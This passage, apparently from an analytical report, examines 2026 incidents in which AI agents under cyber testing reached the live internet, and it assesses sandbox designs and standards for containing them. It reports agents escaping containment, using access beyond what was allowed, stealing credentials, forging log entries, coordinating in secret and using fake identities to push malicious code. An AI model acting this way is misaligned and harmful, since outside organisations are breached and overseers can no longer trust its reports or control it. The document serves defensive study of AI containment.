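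Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. If so, Meta's model had probably received the same false assurance about the internet, although that is an inference from the other cases.

Google's case came to light later. Willison quoted a news report in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. The report compared this to the earlier incidents involving Irregular, in which the models used connections that were already open. The comparison suggests that Google's model did not defeat a working sandbox either, although the headline called the incident a breakout.

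### AISI's open internet connection

AISI ran its own environment, where it tested seven models over 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It kept each agent in a virtual machine separated from the rest of its systems.

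AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included such actions, which is far above the rate in Anthropic's review. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had used the package proxy in a similar way.

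In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records. Opus 4.7 had also found its victim through a chance resemblance.

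AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people or to limit how they used the internet. It says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to go outside the permitted scope to solve the task. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions.

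AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, when an alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself, so detection depended on the agent doing something that would trigger a general security tool.

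AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects, and it admits that the safety margin was sometimes narrow. The maintainer was alert, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The safety margin depended on the caution of these two people, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

AISI also acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI made a similar error when it put the proxy back into service.

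### Three kinds of failure

The cases look alike in headlines, but they call for different repairs.

| Kind of failure | Case | Who ran the environment | How agents reached the internet | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a barrier | OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Unknown flaws in the package proxy | Intrusion into Hugging Face and others |
| Someone left a route open by mistake | Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | Direct connection, credentials in the exercise, or connected target machines | Four organisations breached; personal data read and a user's account deleted |
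| Someone left a route open by mistake | OpenAI, separate test | Irregular | Connection that should have been closed | A real site exploited |
| Someone left a route open by mistake | Meta | Irregular | Connection that should have been closed | One company breached and reportedly altered |
| Someone left a route open by mistake (probably) | Google, May | Irregular | Probably similar to the other Irregular cases | Three companies breached |
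| The tester granted access without adequate limits | AISI, July | AISI | Connection provided for the test | Attempted attacks on real people and projects; no lasting harm found |

Alexander Martin, a journalist at Recorded Future News, contrasts OpenAI's genuine sandbox escape with the incidents caused by Irregular's misconfiguration. ComplexDiscovery likewise separates a sandbox escape from an agent that exceeds its instructions while its sandbox holds. The distinction shows where security spending would help. AISI's virtual machines held, so stronger ones would have made no difference. In most of the Irregular incidents, someone needed to check whether an environment described as offline really was.

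In practice the kinds overlap. Mythos 5 had to find and use credentials before it could get online, so it did more than use access that had been left open. OpenAI's agents set up their first message board without breaking into anything.

Broken or impossible tasks appear in all three kinds. Many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on unsolved problems, Anthropic's research model had lost its target, the early version of Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target, and some of AISI's prompts made the task appear impossible. An agent that cannot finish its task and has hours left has more time and reason to look elsewhere. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a security measure as well as good test design.

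In early August, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Several more have followed, which weakens that caution. But the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the second one at OpenAI, all took place in Irregular's environments. There are three cases when counted by who failed to secure the environment: OpenAI, Irregular and AISI.

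### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, attributes the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, but their background check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and the internal addresses where the model could find the target. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real domain.

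The name clash explains why the models attacked that particular company, but not why they could reach it. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). If the repair was that quick, the fault was probably simple enough for a routine check to find.

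Anthropic's evidence contradicts the claim that there was only one scenario. Its first three incidents each involved a different fictional exercise, and the fourth, which Anthropic disclosed after Irregular's post, involved another. Irregular could still be right that the incidents share one underlying problem, the missing isolation. But if so, the problem affected several exercises, and checking company names more carefully would not have fixed it.

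Critics also wanted to know the total number of victims. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, whom The Record had interviewed, thought the post was heavy on "marketing spin" and used ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one. The complaint is fair. Outsiders can't get the total by adding up the developers' figures, because different models may have attacked the same victim. In the system it entered, Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Irregular is best placed to say how many separate victims there were.

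Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count of six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, though its review was not limited to Irregular's tests. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before each release, so at a rate just below one in 10,000, another incident would still be likely over several releases.

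The firm has a better argument about monitoring. An agent taking a hacking test is constantly attacking things, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything it does, and it is hard to judge whether a particular attack is forbidden. It should be much easier to notice that a supposedly offline environment has contacted a public address, because no legitimate part of the test requires that. Anthropic's wider search began with a similar check, scanning for public addresses and other signs of internet access, and this kind of check could also run during a test.

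Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026) reported that Irregular's post defended internet access as necessary to test hacking ability fully, because real attackers use the internet. This is a reasonable case for giving some tests a controlled connection, and Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI companies and security firms were reconsidering whether to put tests online. But it does not justify the connection in these tests, because the developers believed, and had told the models, that there was none.

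### Does the industry depend on too few evaluators?

One small specialist firm, Irregular, now affects the security of several of the largest AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) pointed out in August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that the firm's website also listed Google as a customer, and Google has since confirmed an incident of its own. Irregular also has links to government testers, having published research with AISI on how to measure models' hacking abilities.

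When four developers hire the same contractor to test their models, a configuration error by the contractor can affect all four, whereas an error in one of four separate test environments should affect only one developer. They also lose a chance to catch the error by comparing results, because similar results from different companies may come from the same faulty set-up.

The incidents demonstrate that risk, but they don't show that more evaluators would make the industry safer. OpenAI's July incident and AISI's both happened in-house, so a developer that drops its contractor may still make its own mistakes. New evaluators would need time to learn how to contain models that can attack like skilled hackers, and several inexperienced firms could leave more connections open than one experienced firm.

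Sharing a contractor even helped after Anthropic found the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular could then examine its work for other customers, which is how Meta learned of its incident. With four unconnected contractors, nobody would have been as well placed to see that an error at one developer might also affect the others.

The strongest reason for concern may be that too few independent people can investigate incidents afterwards. METR helped examine OpenAI's July incident and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four, and AISI also plans to use METR. If METR's methods miss a problem, all three inquiries could miss it. More evaluators would help, provided they did not all rely on the same test environments and the same people to check them.

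### Who should have checked the isolation?

The developers have described the fault differently. Meta and OpenAI pointed to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Anthropic's position is more convincing. Irregular built the network, but Anthropic wrote the instruction that told Claude it was offline, removed the usual filters, and knew better than Irregular what an unreleased model might do. The faulty exit command in January was also Anthropic's. A developer that hands over an unreleased model without its usual filters should not treat a contractor's description of the network as proof of isolation.

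A sensible division would have the contractor build the isolation and test it before each run. The developer should then test it separately, from inside the environment, before letting the model start. Both should receive alerts during the test, and either should be able to stop it. When two organisations share a duty, each may assume the other has done it, so the contract should name the people who carry out each check and require them to record the result.

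Time pressure will make it hard to review transcripts. Irregular says its evaluations usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and Anthropic's affected runs each took up to 34 hours of active work. Nobody could read thousands of transcripts that long before the deadline. Testing whether the machines can reach the internet should take far less time, so there is good reason to require it even when a release is close.

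The contract also needs to cover what happens after someone discovers a fault. SC Media's commentary suggests that anyone who buys an evaluation should ask whether the evaluator could identify the affected runs if it found a configuration error three months later. The commentary argues that current contracts define the targets and rules of a test but leave out the infrastructure it runs on. It recommends borrowing from how companies manage changes to live software, by recording which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed.

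Such records would have made Anthropic's search much easier. The company had no reliable list of the runs connected to the internet, so it had to look for signs of a connection in the transcripts, and its first attempt missed the January incident. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Responsibility towards the victims is less settled, because a contract that specifies which company pays for a mistake cannot bind an outside business that never agreed to be part of the test. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences. None of the four responded.

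## What counts as an adequate sandbox?

An adequate sandbox keeps an agent from affecting anyone outside the test even if one part of the sandbox fails. Isolating the agent's computer is not enough. AISI's agents did not break out of their virtual machines in July 2026, but they still attacked real people over the internet connection AISI had given them. In *Sandboxing and AI*, Kingscote (2026) argues that tests of hacking ability need a whole "sandbox ecosystem", with layers ranging from isolating the computer to monitoring the agent's actions. He thinks an off-the-shelf product may be enough for a coding assistant on someone's own machine.

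The standard also depends on the model. In July, OpenAI said that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit of the sandbox, but a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A gap that had been harmless for months could therefore become dangerous even though nobody had changed the environment.

### From an ordinary process to a separate machine

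Programs access memory, files and devices by sending requests, called system calls, to the operating system's kernel. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can reach. Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI compared the software options in the July talk that The Stack reported.

The weakest option is to run the agent's commands as an ordinary process on the host. It is also the fastest, because the code runs almost natively. The operating system keeps the process out of other programs' memory and checks its permissions. But the process shares the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the agent take control of the whole machine. It usually shares the host's files and network connection too.

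A container is a process with a restricted view of the machine. Linux can hide other processes, files and networks from it, limit its processor time and memory, and block some of its system calls, but the container still shares the host's kernel.

gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, puts another layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts many system calls before they reach the host. Bhardwaj's reservation was that an attacker might take over gVisor and then attack the host from there. The host's kernel is still shared, but an attacker will usually need to get through two layers to control it.

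A microVM has its own kernel, and processor features separate it from the host. It still shares the software that runs the virtual machine, the emulated disks and network devices, and the physical processor and memory.

OpenAI later set its own agents to attack its rebuilt research environment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that some agents escaped from their virtual machines and others communicated through their shared processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. OpenAI fixed the virtual machine flaws and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

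A physically separate machine has its own processor and memory. Its only links to other systems are the ones people create, such as a network cable, a management system or a storage device that staff carry between machines. Complete separation is difficult for an AI agent because the model usually runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so either that link stays open or the model has to run inside the isolated environment too.

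Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres (physically separating them from the internet) would require research teams to work on site. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. His objection is convincing for a company's whole research programme but weaker for a single hacking test, where engineers could put the tools and targets on separate machines and leave one narrow, closely watched link to the model.

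Practitioners disagree about which of the cheaper options is best. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, while Kingscote favours gVisor inside several other defences, with monitoring throughout. For models that can exploit kernel flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July, a microVM seems a sensible minimum, and gVisor could add a useful layer inside it.

### The controls around the sandbox

The safest egress rule blocks every connection except those to a short list of destinations. The list has to include the services that support the test as well as the ones the agent is supposed to use. After the July attack, OpenAI removed many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its testing agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

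On 20 September, a model in training got out of OpenAI's new offline environment because of a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. DNS is easy to overlook because it seems like background infrastructure, but a sandbox that blocks web pages and still allows name lookups has a connection to the outside.

A sandbox doesn't need a live connection to get software packages if engineers vet them in advance and put them on read-only storage, as Jason Keirstead recommended. He also suggested a data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. One diode could carry new packages in, and a second could carry logs out.

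Each run should have its own credentials, which should carry narrow permissions and expire quickly so that a stolen credential soon becomes useless. By contrast, OpenAI records that on 9 July its package server issued access tokens valid for one year to users who had not logged in, although later attempts to use this access to gain administrator rights failed.

Even a strong sandbox may not contain an agent that has credentials, because the agent can use them to act on other machines. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that isolating a single host might not stop an agent with access to several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists credential revocation among the areas participants thought needed more attention.

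Runs should not share any storage that they can write to. The message boards in OpenAI's tests show one reason. Another is that an agent can tamper with files that other runs will use. From 9 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server to replace its stored copy of a trusted container image, the template from which a container starts. Any test that loaded the image would have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The tests should have checked each image against a fixed digital fingerprint before using it.

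Logs are reliable only if the agent cannot change them. The program that carries out an agent's commands is a poor place to keep the only record, as the false entries in the July transcripts showed. A network gateway outside the sandbox can separately record each connection, so investigators can compare the two records.

A person or program also has to watch the run as it happens. Since the July attack, OpenAI has extended its monitoring and added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The classifiers pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. Checking internal activity may help when a model's written reasoning is misleading, as it was when Anthropic's monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident.

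Finally, a named person on duty needs the authority to stop a run and a quick way to do it. Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. If the teams that receive a serious alert cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, such a rule would have stopped the runs by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents read the 956 secrets.

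Responding within an hour can still be too slow. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that participants in the NIST workshop also feared agent failures could outpace human responders. The clearest violations, such as a supposedly offline machine contacting a public address, should therefore stop a run automatically. OpenAI has been working on a way to end evaluations when staff don't answer an alert, and IT之家's *OpenAI 为前沿 AI 训练 / 评估开启“断网闭关”模式，遏制其越狱攻击* reported that the company improved automatic stopping before it resumed training in October.

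### Three published standards of practice

In October 2026, the US government, AISI and OpenAI each published an account of good practice. The US government's account, the broadest of the three, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 16 October. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order on official language.

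National Law Review summarises the practices in five stages. To prepare, operators limit each agent's access, discard infrastructure after one use, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway. To detect problems, they monitor the model, the test software, the host and the network, and place decoys ("canaries") that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. To respond, they preserve evidence, shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Before they restart, they rebuild from verified copies and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. They also notify affected parties and the government, and share what they learned.

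The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. So OpenAI's explanation that its agents found unknown flaws would not by itself meet this standard.

The document also defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The limits can be implicit, so AISI's July case would count even though AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Under these definitions, what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June was probably already a control incident, because agents had taken administrator control of a shared server and were using it to probe the research network.

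*США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, fairly observes that the document collects existing methods into one checklist and adds no fundamentally new ones. The checklist is still useful, because most of the failures described so far happened when someone left out a known precaution or applied it in only some places.

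The AI Security Institute's (AISI) standard consists of the fixes it made to its own testing environment. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that these were in place and that most evaluation activity could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, supported the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

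OpenAI has gone furthest in cutting off the internet. In its offline environment, models browse a large collection of stored web pages and can use tools and applications without connecting to live sites. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), shows that a version of this environment already existed when the model got out on 20 September. OpenAI then paused its frontier training, strengthened the environment and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that each workload runs in a virtual machine and that separate network and cloud barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

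The table compares the three standards. The OpenAI column also includes relevant parts of the August plan.

| Subject | NIST, NSA and CISA | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Short list of destinations, through a monitored gateway | Tighter controls | None in training and "most evaluation"; stored web pages instead |
| Isolation | Minimal access and single-use infrastructure | Environments reassessed | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network control |
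| Contact between agents | Remove hidden channels after an incident | Not among the three announced changes | Only authorised agents may communicate |
| Monitoring | Model, test software, host and network | In real time | Reasoning, actions, internal activity and networks |
| Stopping a run | Automatic shutdown; similar agents paused | Not among the three announced changes | Pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem in time |
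| Outside review | Independent auditors and evaluators | Support from the National Cyber Security Centre | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents; oversight by a board committee |
| People harmed outside the test | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts | Not among the three announced changes | Notify them "where appropriate" |

All three limit internet access, call for monitoring during the run, and do not rely on the model's good behaviour. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, took much the same position in *Securing AI testing environments*. It warns against depending solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns.

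The American practices require senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But they let operators decide how strong a sandbox should be, so a company could follow them and still choose containers. Of the three, only AISI makes test design a main part of the repair, which is welcome because broken or impossible tasks contributed to so many incidents. Its three headings do not cover credentials, though its agents had reused accounts that others left behind.

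OpenAI's phrase "most evaluation" leaves an important exception. Evaluators are most likely to want live access for hacking tests, which are also the most dangerous tests to connect. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction on training until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget noted that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. Without that explanation, outsiders will have trouble judging whether OpenAI has met its condition.

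The American practices cover preserving environments and logs after an incident. But the configuration record that SC Media's commentary recommended is most useful if testers make one for every run, including those that seem uneventful.

AISI evidently considers the question unsettled. On 12 October, it published its view of which technical practices frontier developers need most urgently, and it intends to develop them with industry.

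#### The complaint on behalf of the victims

The sharpest criticism of the American document is that it neglects the organisations that agents attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from four developers and says about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience. The author co-founded Mitiga, a security vendor, and his emphasis on monitoring accounts and cloud logs may suit his business.

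The charge of neglect is partly unfair. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. But most of these steps come after the attack, and none help victims prepare for it.

His argument about timing is stronger. Companies often delete logs after 90 days. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had hacked three companies. A victim that learns of an attack so late may have no evidence left to examine. A notification practice without a firm deadline can therefore fail even if the developer eventually notifies the victim.

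He also complains that the recommended monitoring covers the model, test software, host and network but not identity, meaning the accounts and tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. The document partly addresses this by recommending minimal access and the revocation of credentials. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it also refers to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. But a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. Hugging Face had to replace its own, which is another reason for developers to notify affected companies quickly.

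In separate guidance in May 2026, American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advised businesses that use agents to plan for unexpected behaviour and favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as TinyFish quoted them. This advice may help a company contain its own agents, but it is less useful to a company that has no agents and is attacked by someone else's.

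### The checklist applied to OpenAI's July environment

A checklist of these controls can be tested on the environment that OpenAI restarted on 7 July, after rebuilding the package proxy. The ratings below are judgements based on OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

| Control | OpenAI's environment after the restart | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong separation from the host | Some runs used containers, and agents took control of the virtual machines beneath them | Not met |
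| Connections limited to approved destinations | Direct internet access was blocked, but the package proxy could contact outside addresses | Partly met |
| Packages vetted in advance on read-only storage | The proxy fetched packages during tests, and agents could write to it | Not met |
| One-way transfer hardware | OpenAI's report describes none | Not met |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | New runs had lost the shared login, but the proxy accepted some anonymous requests and issued one-year tokens | Not met |
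| No writable storage shared between runs | Agents left messages in folder names and replaced a stored container image | Not met |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Server records survived, but agents put false entries in at least 96 transcripts | Partly met |
| Live monitoring | Security tools were running, but no monitor checked the agents' reasoning | Partly met |
| A person with the power to stop a run | On-call staff could advise a stop, but had no clear rule or quick way to halt every affected run | Partly met |
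| Containment verified before a restart | OpenAI blocked the known flaws, but agents found another route within hours | Partly met |
| Tasks that can be solved | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Not met |

OpenAI fully met none of the eleven lines and partly met five, but this count overstates the number of separate problems. The rules on connections, packages, credentials and shared storage all depended on the package proxy, so all four failed once agents could misuse it.

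OpenAI drew a similar lesson. Its technical report recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Defence in depth requires this independence. A firewall and a login system provide only one layer of protection if an agent can bypass both by taking over one server.

The lines of the table also differ in importance. The missing data diode would have mattered little if the agents had received their packages on read-only storage with no internet connection. Unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other routes but did not create any. Preparing the packages in advance would have been the best first fix, because it would have dealt with three lines at once.

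It is fair to judge the July environment by most of the standards published in October. Limited permissions, separated networks and strong authentication are long-established precautions, and OpenAI calls them fundamentals in its report. Bhardwaj had publicly explained the case for microVMs before the attack. The standards are less fair for monitoring, since OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI had less reason to expect agents to organise through a package server, at least until its staff saw them do it in May and June.

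The August plan and the offline environment address nearly every item on the checklist, but the escape on 20 September happened after much of this work was done. One wrong setting can make an environment fail a checklist that its design meets, so each item needs regular testing as well as a written policy.

Keeping the settings right is difficult at this scale. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, tired of being told simply to disconnect the models, wrote on X in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test these environments, which need many different tools and resources. This explains why mistakes happen, but it also strengthens the case for a separate network barrier that researchers cannot change when they set up a test.

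### Does strict isolation hide what a model can do?

AISI had a serious reason for giving its agents the internet access a real attacker would have. Without it, an agent may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, and the developer may base its safeguards on that lower score. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* relays an argument by Ava Callegari of WebProNews that a closed test can hide important abilities, while a badly controlled connection moves the risk to people who never agreed to take part.

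How much realism a test loses when it is isolated from the internet depends on what it measures. An ExploitGym task supplies nearly everything the agent needs, so live internet access adds little. Isolation also makes this kind of test more accurate, because an agent with internet access may look for the answer. If OpenAI's July agents had found solutions online and submitted them, their scores would have overstated their hacking skill.

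The loss is greater when the ability involves live systems or other people. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI's July agents targeted real people with invented identities and messages that carried harmful code. AISI had never before seen an agent target real people in this way. Stored web pages would not have revealed this behaviour, because they cannot reply. The discovery is evidence that open tests are valuable, although AISI made it by exposing people to the agents when they had not agreed to take part.

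Testers could keep much of that value with less danger by copying a code-hosting site into the sandbox and having consenting staff play the maintainers. The agent would still have to persuade a person and get its code accepted. But a model may recognise the copy as artificial and behave differently, which matters more when testing what it would choose to do than what it can do. A real connection doesn't remove this problem, since Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation.

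Callegari recommends expanding agents' access in steps. Agents would start on simulated networks with artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would access outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. This is better than using one level of isolation for every test. It also requires evaluators to explain which result they could not get at the safer level.

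Clear instructions can reduce the danger without removing any of the agent's tools. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products. OpenAI does not report how the change affected test scores. In Anthropic's replays, reminders soon lost much of their effect, so instructions can only supplement a network barrier.

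Isolation is also expensive and slows research. OpenAI says its higher security standards have greatly increased its research costs and caused delays. A developer may therefore want a more open environment, but these reasons have little to do with realism, and an outside organisation should not have to bear the risk to save a developer time.

When a sandbox makes a test less accurate, evaluators can report the score as a minimum and recommend stronger safeguards than the score alone would justify. Deciding how much stronger to make them will involve some guesswork, and the guess may be poor for an ability that depends heavily on live access. But the developer can correct an estimate after further testing, whereas Hugging Face could not undo the theft of its credentials.

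## How can anyone show that a sandbox will hold?

Nobody can prove that a sandbox will hold, because nobody can list every flaw that a capable agent might find. A developer can still collect evidence by having strong attackers try to get out and by timing how long its staff take to stop an escape. By November 2026, OpenAI had fairly good evidence that it could detect an escape quickly. Its evidence that it could prevent one was weaker, and outsiders had checked little of it.

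### Why a list of controls is not enough

A list of controls records what engineers meant to build. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to a lack of egress filtering, so nothing blocked outgoing traffic from test environments that the company believed were offline. Anyone who read the description of those environments would have thought they had a control that did not exist.

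OpenAI's July environment is a harder case because its control did exist. The network blocked direct connections, as intended, but the agents reached the internet through the package proxy. Orange Cyberdefense, a security vendor, distinguishes between having no direct internet access and being unable to reach the internet. An engineer can confirm that there is no direct access by checking the settings. Whether the agent can reach the internet at all depends on every machine it can reach and on undiscovered flaws, so the engineer has to attack the environment to learn much about it.

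AISI tried something like this on one of its own sandboxes. It blocked outside network access except through internal proxies to language models, then told OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, to learn what it could about its deployment. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. Nothing escaped, but information about who runs a test and which services surround it helps an agent decide where to look for a way out. A checklist would not have revealed how much the agent could learn.

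Alarms need testing too, preferably against attacks that their designers haven't studied. OpenAI's replay of the July attack did not meet that standard, and its result is also hard to interpret. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. If the alert came close to 30 hours before the breach, it would have come roughly two days after the agents first reached the internet, so OpenAI may have counted the 30 minutes from a later escape.

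A tougher test would use flaws that the defenders don't know about. One team could plant 20 weaknesses in a copy of the environment and ask another team to find them. If the second team found 18, it would probably also miss some real flaws, perhaps about one in ten if the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones. Without such a check, a report that testers found nothing could mean either that the sandbox is strong or that the search was poor.

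### How many quiet runs would be enough?

A long record of runs without an escape, which a developer might also cite, is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose 1,000 independent runs produce no escapes. If the chance of an escape is *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that upper limit, another 20,000 runs would produce about 60 escapes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, so 20,000 is a realistic number.

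Even at a much lower rate of 1 escape per 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. The table gives the chance at other rates.

| Chance of escape per run (illustrative) | Expected escapes in 20,000 runs | Chance of at least one | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 60 | Almost 100% | About 1,000 |
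| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% | About 3 million |

To have a 95% chance of completing 20,000 runs without an escape, a developer would need an escape rate of about 1 in 390,000 runs. Demonstrating this rate would take more than a million runs without an escape, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

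The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every escape, but Anthropic missed a batch of transcripts when it first searched its records. If a search catches only half of all escapes, the escape rate could be as high as about 6 in 1,000 even after 1,000 runs with no detected escapes. At that rate, 20,000 runs would include about 120 escapes.

The least realistic assumption is that runs are independent. In July, one agent's discovery could reach dozens of others within hours through the message board. If runs were independent and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape, the chance of ten or more escapes in 20,000 runs would be only about 1 in 20,000. But about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once an agent posts a working route, the chance of escape is no longer small for any agent that reads the post. Testing agents alone, even a thousand times,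 is therefore weak evidence of what that many agents would do if they could communicate.

Runs in the same environment also share its settings. If one setting is wrong, it may be wrong in all 1,000 runs, and if someone changes a setting afterwards, the earlier runs tested a different sandbox. The model also changes throughout training, so earlier runs tested a different version of it.

### Did OpenAI's August repairs work?

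After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also assessed each workload before letting it resume. Even so, a misconfiguration gave a model in the new offline environment limited internet access on 20 September.

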